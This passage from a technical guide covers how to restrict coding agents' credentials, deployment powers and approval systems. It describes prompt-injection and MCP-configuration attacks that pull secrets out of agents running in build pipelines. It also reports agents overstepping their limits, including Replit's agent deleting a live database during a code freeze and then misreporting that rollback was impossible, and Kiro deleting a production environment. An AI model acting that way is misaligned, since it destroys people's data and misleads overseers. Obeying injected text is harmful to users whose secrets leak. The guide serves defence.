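| Name in the cloud log | The developer | The agent, acting for the developer |
| Expires | 21:00 | 11:00 |
| Use to a thief at 10:20 | 10 hours 40 minutes of full control | 40 minutes of reading one service's logs |

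The difference in risk is larger than the difference in hours suggests, because a thief with an administrator's session can create a new login within a minute or two and keep using it after the session expires at 21:00. Expiry limits the damage only if the credential can't be used to create others, as is the case with the reading role.

Read-only access can also expose sensitive data. A cloud provider's general-purpose read-only role may cover customer records or the settings of running services, where teams sometimes keep passwords. The role in the example is therefore limited to one service. That service's logs may still contain secrets, or text from outsiders that could carry a prompt injection.

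The role also offers little protection if the agent can still find the administrator's session. The agent will eventually try something the role doesn't allow, and may then look for another login. The broker should assume the role outside the sandbox and pass in only the temporary credential, and the agent should not be able to read the developer's own cloud files.

The agent can't restart the service. If it concludes that a restart is needed, it reports what it found, and the developer either restarts the service or separately grants permission for that one operation. If the agent is still reading logs at 11:00, the broker can renew the role after checking that the task is still open. These delays are small compared with reviewing everything an administrator could have changed since the morning.

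### Secret stores and credential brokers

Not every service accepts short-lived credentials. Many databases and outside services still use a password or a fixed API key. Organisations often keep these passwords and keys in a secret store, such as HashiCorp Vault or 1Password. An agent can access a stored secret in three ways, with very different results.

The broadest form of access is a login to the secret store itself. The agent can read every secret the login covers, probably including many unrelated to the task. The store may record each read, but if the login is the developer's, it records them under the developer's name. This is another case of inherited access, but here the most valuable files are all in one place.

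A narrower choice is to fetch one secret and put it in the agent's environment. That limits the loss to one secret, but the agent can see its value, which can then be copied elsewhere. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where copies collect: the model's context, conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. A later prompt injection, or an ordinary mistake by the model, can then reveal the secret from any of these copies.

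Some copied credentials end up in public. Docker describes how an agent, asked to connect a program to an outside service, reads the environment file to find the key's name. The key's real value is then in the agent's context, and the agent may write it into a test or configuration file instead of a placeholder.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Of the commits that credited Claude Code as a co-author, 3.2 percent contained a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. These figures don't establish how the secrets came to be published.

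Docker cites the doubled rate for AI-assisted code but doesn't mention that the gap had closed. GitGuardian's monthly figures show that Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. Its commits were also around twice as long for much of the year, which gave them more room for a secret. GitGuardian adds that developers decide what to push, so the figures describe people working with an agent, not the agent alone.

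Secrets also commonly leak through configuration files for MCP servers. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked. It partly blames set-up guides with instructions to paste a key straight into the file. If the file is in a repository, a careless commit can then publish the key.

The third way is a credential broker that adds the secret to the agent's request on its way out. In Docker's version, the steps are as follows:

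1. The user saves the key in the host computer's keychain, outside the sandbox, and lists the sites it is for.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder in place of the key.
3. A program in the sandbox sends a request containing the placeholder.
4. A proxy on the host checks the destination. If it is on the key's list, the proxy puts in the real key and forwards the request.
5. The reply goes back to the sandbox.

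The agent can use the service without ever holding the key, so it can't print it, commit it or send it to a stranger.

Kenney and colleagues tested a similar broker, Corvic Security Vault, in September 2026. Code in a sandbox could name a connection but held no secret, and the vault added the credential only to requests for that connection's own site. In one experiment, the code sent GitHub a request without a credential, and GitHub responded as it would to a logged-in user. The researchers then looked for the credential in environment variables, in a dozen usual file locations and in the parts of the request visible to the code. They also sent requests to services that repeat back whatever they receive and to an unrelated service, and the vault did not attach the credential to any of them. All 16 checks matched the researchers' predictions.

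That demonstration is useful but small. The researchers work for the company that makes the vault, they ran 16 checks rather than a sustained attack, and they did not test redirects or a permitted site that had become malicious. One connection also failed because its administrator-side settings put the key in the wrong part of the request. The key stayed private, but a broker evidently has to match each service's rules, which means more work for a team with many services.

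A broker cannot prevent misuse of a service it permits. If the stored GitHub token can delete branches, the broker will also attach it to a request to delete one. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, using their own judgement rather than measurements. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15, because hiding a token doesn't reduce what it can do.

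One example in Docker's instructions takes the token from the developer's logged-in GitHub tool and saves it in the broker for every sandbox to use. The agent never sees the token, yet it can do nearly everything on GitHub that the developer can. A broker should hold a narrow token made for the agent, and should check what operation each request performs as well as which site it goes to. Kenney and colleagues recommend fixed rules, outside the model, for the method, address and amount of data in each request.

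Other gaps depend on the set-up. Corvic's vault adds credentials to web requests, so a database that uses its own protocol would need another method. Some services will create a new key on request and return it in the reply, where the agent can read it. The agent can also still read an environment file in a shared project folder, including its real values. When several agents share a machine, the broker has to identify which one is calling. *Aegis OS* does this by giving each sandbox a random token, so that one agent can't use another's access.

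A broker also gathers secrets in one place, which makes it worth attacking. GitGuardian reported that a flaw in Smithery, which hosts MCP servers, exposed a token with control over more than 3,000 servers and the keys of thousands of customers. A broker on the developer's machine holds fewer secrets than a shared one, though malware on that machine may be able to reach it.

### Recommended defaults at first use

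The defaults below apply when an agent first opens a project, before anyone has shown that the task needs more access. They combine the measures above, but nobody has tested them together. Each later grant should cover only one resource and one operation, and should expire.

| Credential | Stranger's code | Employer's code, new to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Git credential helper | Off; the user obtains the code first | Off; the user clones the repository, then adds a one-repository token if the task needs it |
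| SSH agent | Forwarding off | Forwarding off |
| Cloud session | None | None; later, a read-only role for one test resource, for an hour or less |
| Cluster settings | None | None; later, a separate file with read access to one test cluster |
| Package-registry token | None; public packages only | Read-only token for the private registry, through a broker |
| Browser session | New profile with no logins | New profile with no logins |
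| Environment files | Placeholder values | Placeholder or test-only values, with the real file outside the agent's copy |
| Connected MCP servers | All off | All off; the user turns on one by name, with a read-only account where possible |
| Secret store | No login and no secrets | No login; a broker may use one narrow secret for one service |

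## Deployment tools, build pipelines and production systems

The defaults above leave out deployment, which needs stricter treatment because it changes systems that other people rely on. A developer can replace an agent's copy of a repository if the agent spoils it, but restoring a deleted customer database from a backup still loses everything customers entered after that backup was made. Some effects cannot be undone, such as an email that a faulty release sends to every customer.

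### Four deployment powers

"Deployment access" usually combines four powers:

| Power | What the agent can do | Who a mistake affects | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Push a branch and open a pull request | Reviewers | Close the pull request |
| Merging | Add the change to the shared main branch | Everyone who builds on that branch | Revert the change, if nobody has released it |
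| Releasing | Put a chosen version into use | Customers | Return to the previous version, unless the release changed stored data or sent something out |
| Altering live systems | Change running servers, settings or data directly | Customers, immediately | Rebuild or restore from a backup, if there is one |

Common tools bundle several permissions. A token that can push a branch can often merge it too. Many teams have a build pipeline, a series of automatic steps that tests, packages and releases the software. Some pipelines release every change to the main branch, so permission to merge is also permission to release. A cloud administrator's login can both publish a new version of a service and delete the servers.

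Someone therefore has to find out what each action triggers before giving an agent any of these permissions. A newcomer to an employer's codebase should ask a colleague.

### Two production incidents

In December 2025, an outage interrupted Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. Rosner-Uddin's Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee quoted in the article said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention" (Tom's Hardware, *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*).

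Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. An AWS spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. The Financial Times also reported at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

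The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and a role with too many permissions would explain why the deletion succeeded. The accounts differ in which of these they call the cause. Amazon's comparison with other tools is a little generous to Kiro, since an ordinary tool doesn't decide to rebuild an environment. But the role matters more for anyone setting permissions, because a narrower one would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent decided. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

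Another dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. According to press reports cited by Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference to AI was later removed. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old wiki. Limiting an agent's access doesn't prevent damage if a person with production access follows its bad advice.

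The best-known case of a coding agent deleting a production database happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service for building and hosting applications in one place. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He wrote on X that he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

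Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases is the more important change, because an agent connected only to a development database can't delete the production one, even if it ignores an instruction like Lemkin's freeze. The agent's mistake about the rollback is a reason to check the damage independently instead of relying on the agent's report.

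### Letting a pipeline apply the change

Both agents could act directly on a live system. A safer arrangement lets the agent propose changes and leaves the rest to people and a pipeline with its own identity:

1. The agent pushes a branch and opens a pull request, using a token that can't merge.
2. The pipeline builds and tests the branch in a job that has no deployment credentials.
3. If the change affects infrastructure, the pipeline produces a preview. Terraform, for example, builds cloud systems from a written description. It can compare that description with its record of the running systems and list what it would create, change or destroy.
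4. Someone other than the person who requested the work reviews the code and the preview, then merges the change.
5. A release job, which runs only from the main branch, waits for approval, obtains a short-lived credential and applies the change.

Someone other than the requester should review the agent's changes, because the requester is, in effect, the author. A requester who is new to the project may also not recognise a dangerous change. GitHub has a similar rule for its cloud-based Copilot agent. If a repository requires an approving review, the person who asked Copilot for the pull request can't provide it.

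The preview is especially useful for a change like Kiro's. Deleting and recreating an environment would appear as a long list of resources to destroy, which a reviewer would probably question if the task was a small fix. A preview is less useful for data changes, because a database migration may appear only as a script, with no indication of how many records it will alter. The team should first run the migration on a copy of the data and check that they can restore a backup.

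The main objection to this arrangement is that it's slow, which matters most during an outage. An on-call engineer may reasonably skip the pipeline and fix the live system directly with their own login, while the agent can still read logs and suggest the fix. A developer working alone has no second reviewer, but may still notice a deletion by previewing the change before applying it.

### How an agent can bypass the pipeline

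The separation fails if the agent can edit the pipeline's definition, which on GitHub and similar hosts is a file in the repository. If an agent pushes a branch with an altered definition, the host may run the new version before anyone reviews it. If that run has access to deployment secrets, the agent can release software without merging anything. The Nx attackers obtained the project's publishing token in a similar way.

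GitHub requires a separate token permission to edit workflow files, which define its pipelines. An agent without that permission can still change what a pipeline does, because the pipeline runs the project's build scripts and tests, which the agent often has to edit. The team should therefore keep deployment secrets out of every job that runs unreviewed code. On GitHub, the team can store these secrets in a protected environment, which makes them available only to jobs from chosen branches and can also require a named person's approval first.

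Previews carry a similar risk because Terraform can run programs while it prepares one, and the files under review can determine which programs run. A preview of an unreviewed branch therefore needs a read-only identity with no access to secrets or customer data. The live systems may also change between the preview and the release, so the release job should apply the exact plan that the reviewer saw and stop if that plan is out of date.

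An agent using an administrator's login may be able to ignore all of these protections, because many hosts let administrators bypass review rules.

### Agents inside build systems

Some agents run inside the build system. GMO Flatt Security describes one example, Claude Code's GitHub Action, which can review code, label issues and write code in response to comments. If the owner doesn't specify a token, the action uses the Claude GitHub App's token. This makes set-up easier, but the owner may never consider what that token allows.

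An agent in a build system works without a user present, so no trust dialog or approval prompt appears. On a public project, anyone can write the issues and pull requests the agent reads. If the agent also has access to secrets and can change the repository, it has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

Adversa AI's TrustFall research includes an attack on this arrangement that doesn't depend on the model. The official Claude Code action automatically enables a project's MCP servers, so an attacker only has to add a server definition to a pull request. When the workflow runs on that branch, the server starts and can read any secret available to the job, such as deployment keys or cloud logins. Adversa AI tested this on its own repository with a fake secret, which its collector received seconds after the workflow started.

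Anthropic argues that the user consented by accepting the trust dialog, but that argument doesn't work well for a build server, where nobody sees the dialog. The team chose to install the action, but did so before the stranger opened the pull request.

Adversa AI recommends running Claude Code in the build system only on branches whose commits someone has reviewed. It also advises teams to keep production credentials away from any job that runs the agent on pull-request code, and to require human review when a pull request changes the MCP configuration.

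At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security showed that an attacker could gain similar access just by opening a public issue. He tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex on their vendors' own repositories, using the default configurations, according to Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, also describes the vendors' responses:

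| Agent | Weakness | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A safety check treated part of a Git command as harmless text, but Git ran it as a program. Later flaws let secrets out through reads that needed no approval, and through public download counts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. | Anthropic removed shell access, issued several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. |
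| Gemini CLI | Google had removed secrets from the environment of each command, but the command could still read them from its parent process. | Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed how the agent handles trust when no user is present. |
| Codex | An agent could write instructions into AGENTS.md, which a second agent with more permissions then followed. | OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input. |

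Witts describes a common pattern in which one part of the program marks something as safe and another part later uses it with more authority than the original check allowed for. The Codex case shows the risk for staged permissions. If an agent moves to a higher stage in the same workspace, files it wrote at the lower stage can influence how it uses its new access.

Microsoft (2026) found another way for Claude Code's action to expose secrets while processing untrusted GitHub content. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* traces it to the agent's file-reading tool, which lacked the restrictions Anthropic had placed on shell commands. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128. As with Gemini CLI, the vendor had blocked one route to the secrets but left another open. Keeping secrets out of the job avoids the need to block each route.

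These were researchers' demonstrations, but trackr.live also reports a real attack, citing The Hacker News. In February 2026, attackers compromised a workflow that used the Claude Code action at Cline, another coding agent, and stole a token for publishing to npm. They then published a malicious version of Cline, which was available for about eight hours. The attack put anyone who installed that version at risk, as well as the workflow's owners.

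All the flaws Meged found now have patches, according to Witts, but a vendor's patch can't correct every project's workflow. OpenAI reorganised its own jobs, and any project with a similar arrangement has to do the same. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

A team can also separate proposing changes from applying them inside the build system. For example, an agent that labels issues can run without a repository token and write its suggested label to a file. A second job, which doesn't use a model, checks the label against a fixed list and applies it. An issue containing malicious instructions might then get the wrong label, but it couldn't trigger a release. The agent still needs a key to access its model, and a credential broker outside the job should hold it.

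### GitHub's approval rule for outside contributors

GitHub partly protects public projects from hostile pull requests. When someone submits changes from a fork (their own copy of the repository), GitHub can hold back the project's workflows until a person with write access approves the run. By default, this applies to first-time contributors. A stricter setting covers all outside contributors, which is safer because an attacker can get past the default by first contributing something harmless, such as a spelling correction.

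When a fork's pull request starts a workflow, GitHub also normally withholds the project's secrets and gives the workflow a read-only token. An agent that reviews outside contributions usually needs a secret key to reach its model, so maintainers may choose a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, which runs the project's own version of the workflow with access to secrets. GitHub does not hold these runs for approval, and they become dangerous if the workflow fetches the contributor's files and runs an agent or build on them.

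The approval rule doesn't cover issues either. If a workflow starts an agent whenever someone opens an issue, a stranger can reach the agent without submitting a pull request. Novee's attacks began this way, so stricter approval for pull requests would not have prevented them. The owner has to limit who can start the agent, what it can access, or both.

When GitHub requires approval before running code, the approver still has to decide whether the code is safe. They should first check for changes to workflow files, build scripts and agent configuration.

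### Which powers belong at first use

An agent should have none of the four powers when it first opens a codebase, because it can explain the code, run the tests in a sandbox and prepare a fix without them. The sandbox should exclude the developer's logged-in deployment tools, which may give the agent all four powers.

An agent working on a stranger's code rarely needs access to deployment tools, build pipelines or production systems. A take-home exercise has nothing to deploy, and a user who wants to contribute a fix to an open-source project can read the fix and push it themselves.

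For an employer's code, the agent can get permission to propose changes during the first session, once a person has read them. This permission should cover creating branches and opening pull requests in one repository, but not merging or editing workflow files. Before the first push, someone who knows the project should confirm what the push will trigger. If a push to any branch starts a job with production credentials, the developer should keep the work local until the team has fixed the pipeline.

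Only people and the pipeline should merge code, release it or change live systems. The agent may later be able to request a release, as in stage 6 of the table of stages. A reasonable exception is a disposable test environment with its own account, no customer data and a spending limit. The agent can deploy, break and rebuild the service there because the team can delete the whole environment afterwards.

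## Who approves each action: people, saved rules and classifiers

Merges and releases are rare enough for a person to approve each one. Smaller actions, such as running a test or fetching a package, are far more frequent. If the agent's stage doesn't determine whether one is allowed, the harness can ask the user, apply a rule the user saved earlier, or have another model decide.

### What people catch

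Users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve most of them, and the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some proposals, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

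A study of 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor, gives better evidence. The testers did coding work in a special test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. The table fills in some cells by subtraction from Anthropic's totals:

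| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers would have added little as a second check, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

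The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people who face a stream of similar, mostly harmless questions stop reading them. Part of the drop could also reflect a change in who was answering, since testers who click quickly may see more prompts.

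The size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also studying its own product. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so an approver that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The danger was visible in the text of the prompt, which it often isn't in an unfamiliar repository.

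Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. But people may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some or all of the difference.

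People can approve bad actions even when they aren't fatigued. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script shows only the script's name, so even an attentive user might not know whether to refuse.

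*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that permission prompts in current products usually show a raw command on a single line, while file edits come with more informative displays, such as previews of changes. The same survey reports that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent, which leaves users more attention for the rest. The interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that prompts could also show whether the user can undo an action. They also suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to keep moving, so a harness shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

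### What saved rules add up to

Users who tire of prompts can save an allow rule. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully.

Set notation shows how such rules accumulate. Let *S* be the set of actions that the sandbox permits, and let *R*₁ to *R*ₙ be the sets of actions that match each saved rule. The set *A* of actions that run without asking is then:

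*A* = *S* ∪ *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ

An action is in *A* if it belongs to at least one of these sets, so a new rule can enlarge *A* but never shrink it. A tight sandbox and ten narrow rules give little protection if an eleventh rule matches nearly every action.

A rule for a script interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python, has this effect:

1. The rule matches any command that begins with `python`, whatever comes after it.
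2. What comes after it is a program, which the agent can write itself or find in the repository.
3. A Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, including a shell.
4. Almost anything the user's account can do is therefore possible through some command that the rule matches.

In Codex, such a rule can let the command run outside the sandbox as well.

Rules of this kind are common. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have interpreter rules, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. The combined share is therefore either 48 percent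 or about 24 percent of active users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes "a sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI who allow every command beginning with `python`. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with its protections off.

Claude Code suspends the broadest rules when a session enters auto mode and restores them when the session leaves that mode. These include rules for any shell command, for interpreters and for package managers' general "run" commands. Anthropic describes its list of these rules as best-effort and says it will inevitably be incomplete.

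Narrow rules stay in force, and they are riskier in an unfamiliar repository than they appear. `npm test` runs whatever script the repository defines, so a rule that allows it is reasonable when the user knows the project's tests, but in a stranger's project it allows whatever the stranger put there. If the rule is in the user's personal settings, it applies to every new project, and the commands it allows never reach the classifier. Claude Code has a setting that sends all shell commands to the classifier, and it makes sense to turn this on before opening unfamiliar code.

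Users can also save rules that restrict the agent. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode, and an ask rule forces a prompt even in auto mode. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends ask rules for users who want to approve every push or pull request. Deny and ask rules both match the command as written, so a rule about pushes may not catch a script that pushes.

Saved rules work better when each has its own limit. *Options, Not Clicks* tests ConLeash, a system that ties every "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, such as a particular resource. The comparison version allowed unrestricted use of the tool.

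But writing rules in advance doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three arrangements among 113 people with no professional software background. One group was asked to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and the third wrote rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. All three groups supervised the same 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

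The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Developers might write firmer rules, but an "ask" rule helps only if the person then reads the prompt.

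### How auto mode decides

Auto mode hands most of these decisions to an action classifier. Anthropic describes the order in which Claude Code evaluates an action, and its March 2026 post explains the classifier's two stages:

1. The harness applies the user's saved rules, apart from the broad allow rules it has set aside.
2. It allows actions that only read, and file edits inside the working directory, without consulting the classifier. Some protected files are an exception, and the first read outside the working directory prompts the user.
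3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier's first stage, including most shell commands and web requests. This stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After repeated blocks, the harness returns to asking the user.

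The last step fails when nobody is present. In an ordinary non-interactive run, the harness then refuses the action and the agent keeps working, whereas in the March design the harness ended the run.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions (except simple reads and searches) and the project's CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. If a file instructs the agent to send secrets to a website and the agent tries to do so, the classifier receives the attempted action without the file's instruction and can compare that action with what the user asked for.

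Withholding tool output from the classifier also hides useful facts. If the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since added a few facts back. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness reports to the classifier whether any exists. A separate scanner checks incoming tool output for prompt injection and warns the agent about suspicious text.

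### What the classifier misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

| Test | Actions | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked, in internal use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure represents about nine actions, and with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent.

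In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic said auto mode was much better for people who had turned approval off, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The later tester study suggests that few people review that carefully for long.

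Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it, but these included some attacks that Apollo had shared to help with the changes. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The 7 percent isn't directly comparable with the 17 percent, because Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the classifier, while the 52 overeager actions came from ordinary work.

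### Which sessions start in auto mode

Auto mode has gone from an option to the usual starting point within a year. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original announcement, told developers how to switch it on. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default on its individual and Team plans. By late November, Anthropic listed these defaults for users who had not chosen a mode:

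| Session | Starting mode |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, in a terminal or VS Code | Auto |
| Enterprise plans, the Claude API and cloud providers, in a terminal or VS Code | Auto from version 2.1.283; Manual before that |
| Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Manual |
| Non-interactive runs | Manual from version 2.1.302 |

A session also starts in Manual mode if an administrator has disabled auto mode or the chosen model doesn't support it.

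### Codex's automatic review

Codex's Auto-review also replaces the human approver with a model, but it reviews far fewer actions. The main agent works inside the sandbox without review. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox's limits, such as reach a blocked website or edit a file outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing the reviewer without changing the sandbox's limits.

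Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code or sending data out. Including deletion and tampering cases lowers the second figure to 90.2 percent, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious.

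Unlike auto mode's classifier, Codex's reviewer receives tool output and can occasionally look up missing facts. It can therefore check where a job's name came from, but hostile text can also reach it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try prompt injections against both products. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with approvals off, compared with 19.03 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. So most of the difference between the products came from the models, and the test shows little about how much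 auto mode's classifier adds. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser tools, without either company's browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

### Auto mode in an unfamiliar repository

By default, auto mode trusts the working directory and the remote repositories configured for it when the session starts. It also lets the agent install packages the project declares. Yet the March list of blocked actions includes running code cloned from external repositories.

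If a developer clones a stranger's project and starts Claude Code in that folder, the stranger's code is in the trusted working directory, and the stranger's list of packages determines what the agent may install. If the developer instead starts Claude Code in their own project and asks the agent to clone and run the stranger's project, the rule against external code applies. Auto mode can therefore treat the same code differently depending on where the session began.

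This default suits an employer's repository, where colleagues have chosen the packages and the remote belongs to the company. For a stranger's repository, it amounts to assuming that the user checked the code before starting the session, when the user may have started it to find out whether the code was safe. The classifier still reviews most shell commands and can block an obvious attempt to send secrets out, but it has no information about what a package's installation script will do.

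Anthropic prevents a project's settings from changing the classifier's rules, because a stranger could otherwise add exceptions. But the classifier also reads the project's CLAUDE.md, where a stranger could describe a risky step as routine.

The user's own messages carry more weight. *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode allowed every action tested when the user's message contained the instruction for it. Anthropic intends some prohibitions to hold even when the user requests the action, but a direct request can lift many others. A newcomer who pastes setup instructions from a stranger's README into the prompt may therefore be treated as having authorised them.

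The classifier's biggest weakness in unfamiliar code is that a command's text often doesn't show what the command will do. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking request runs a tool from the repository that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also used SABER, an existing set of 682 tasks with more varied harms.

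The researchers compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an offline container before deciding whether to approve it. Caper records what the command changed and which connections it attempted, then gives a model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

| Approval system | SABER tasks harmed | Hidden-harm tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
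|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper, in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode prevented little of the hidden harm. In one task, the user asked for a database migration, and auto mode allowed the agent to run the project's migration command, which also dropped three tables. Caper blocked the command after recording that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

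A stricter classifier wouldn't solve this. When Wu and colleagues gave their approver the whole conversation without a record of effects, the harm rate fell to 17.6 percent, but the approver also blocked 61.8 percent of the safe counterparts to the harmful cases. With the record, it could usually tell the harmful and safe cases apart.

The exact figures for auto mode may not match ordinary use. Wu and colleagues ran the official program but used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier and a different company's model as the agent. They also designed both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks. None of the tasks included an attacker who adapts to Caper, for example by writing a script that does no harm when run in a sandbox. They left out Codex because most of these harms occur inside the workspace, where Auto-review doesn't run.

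### Blocking an action for the right reason

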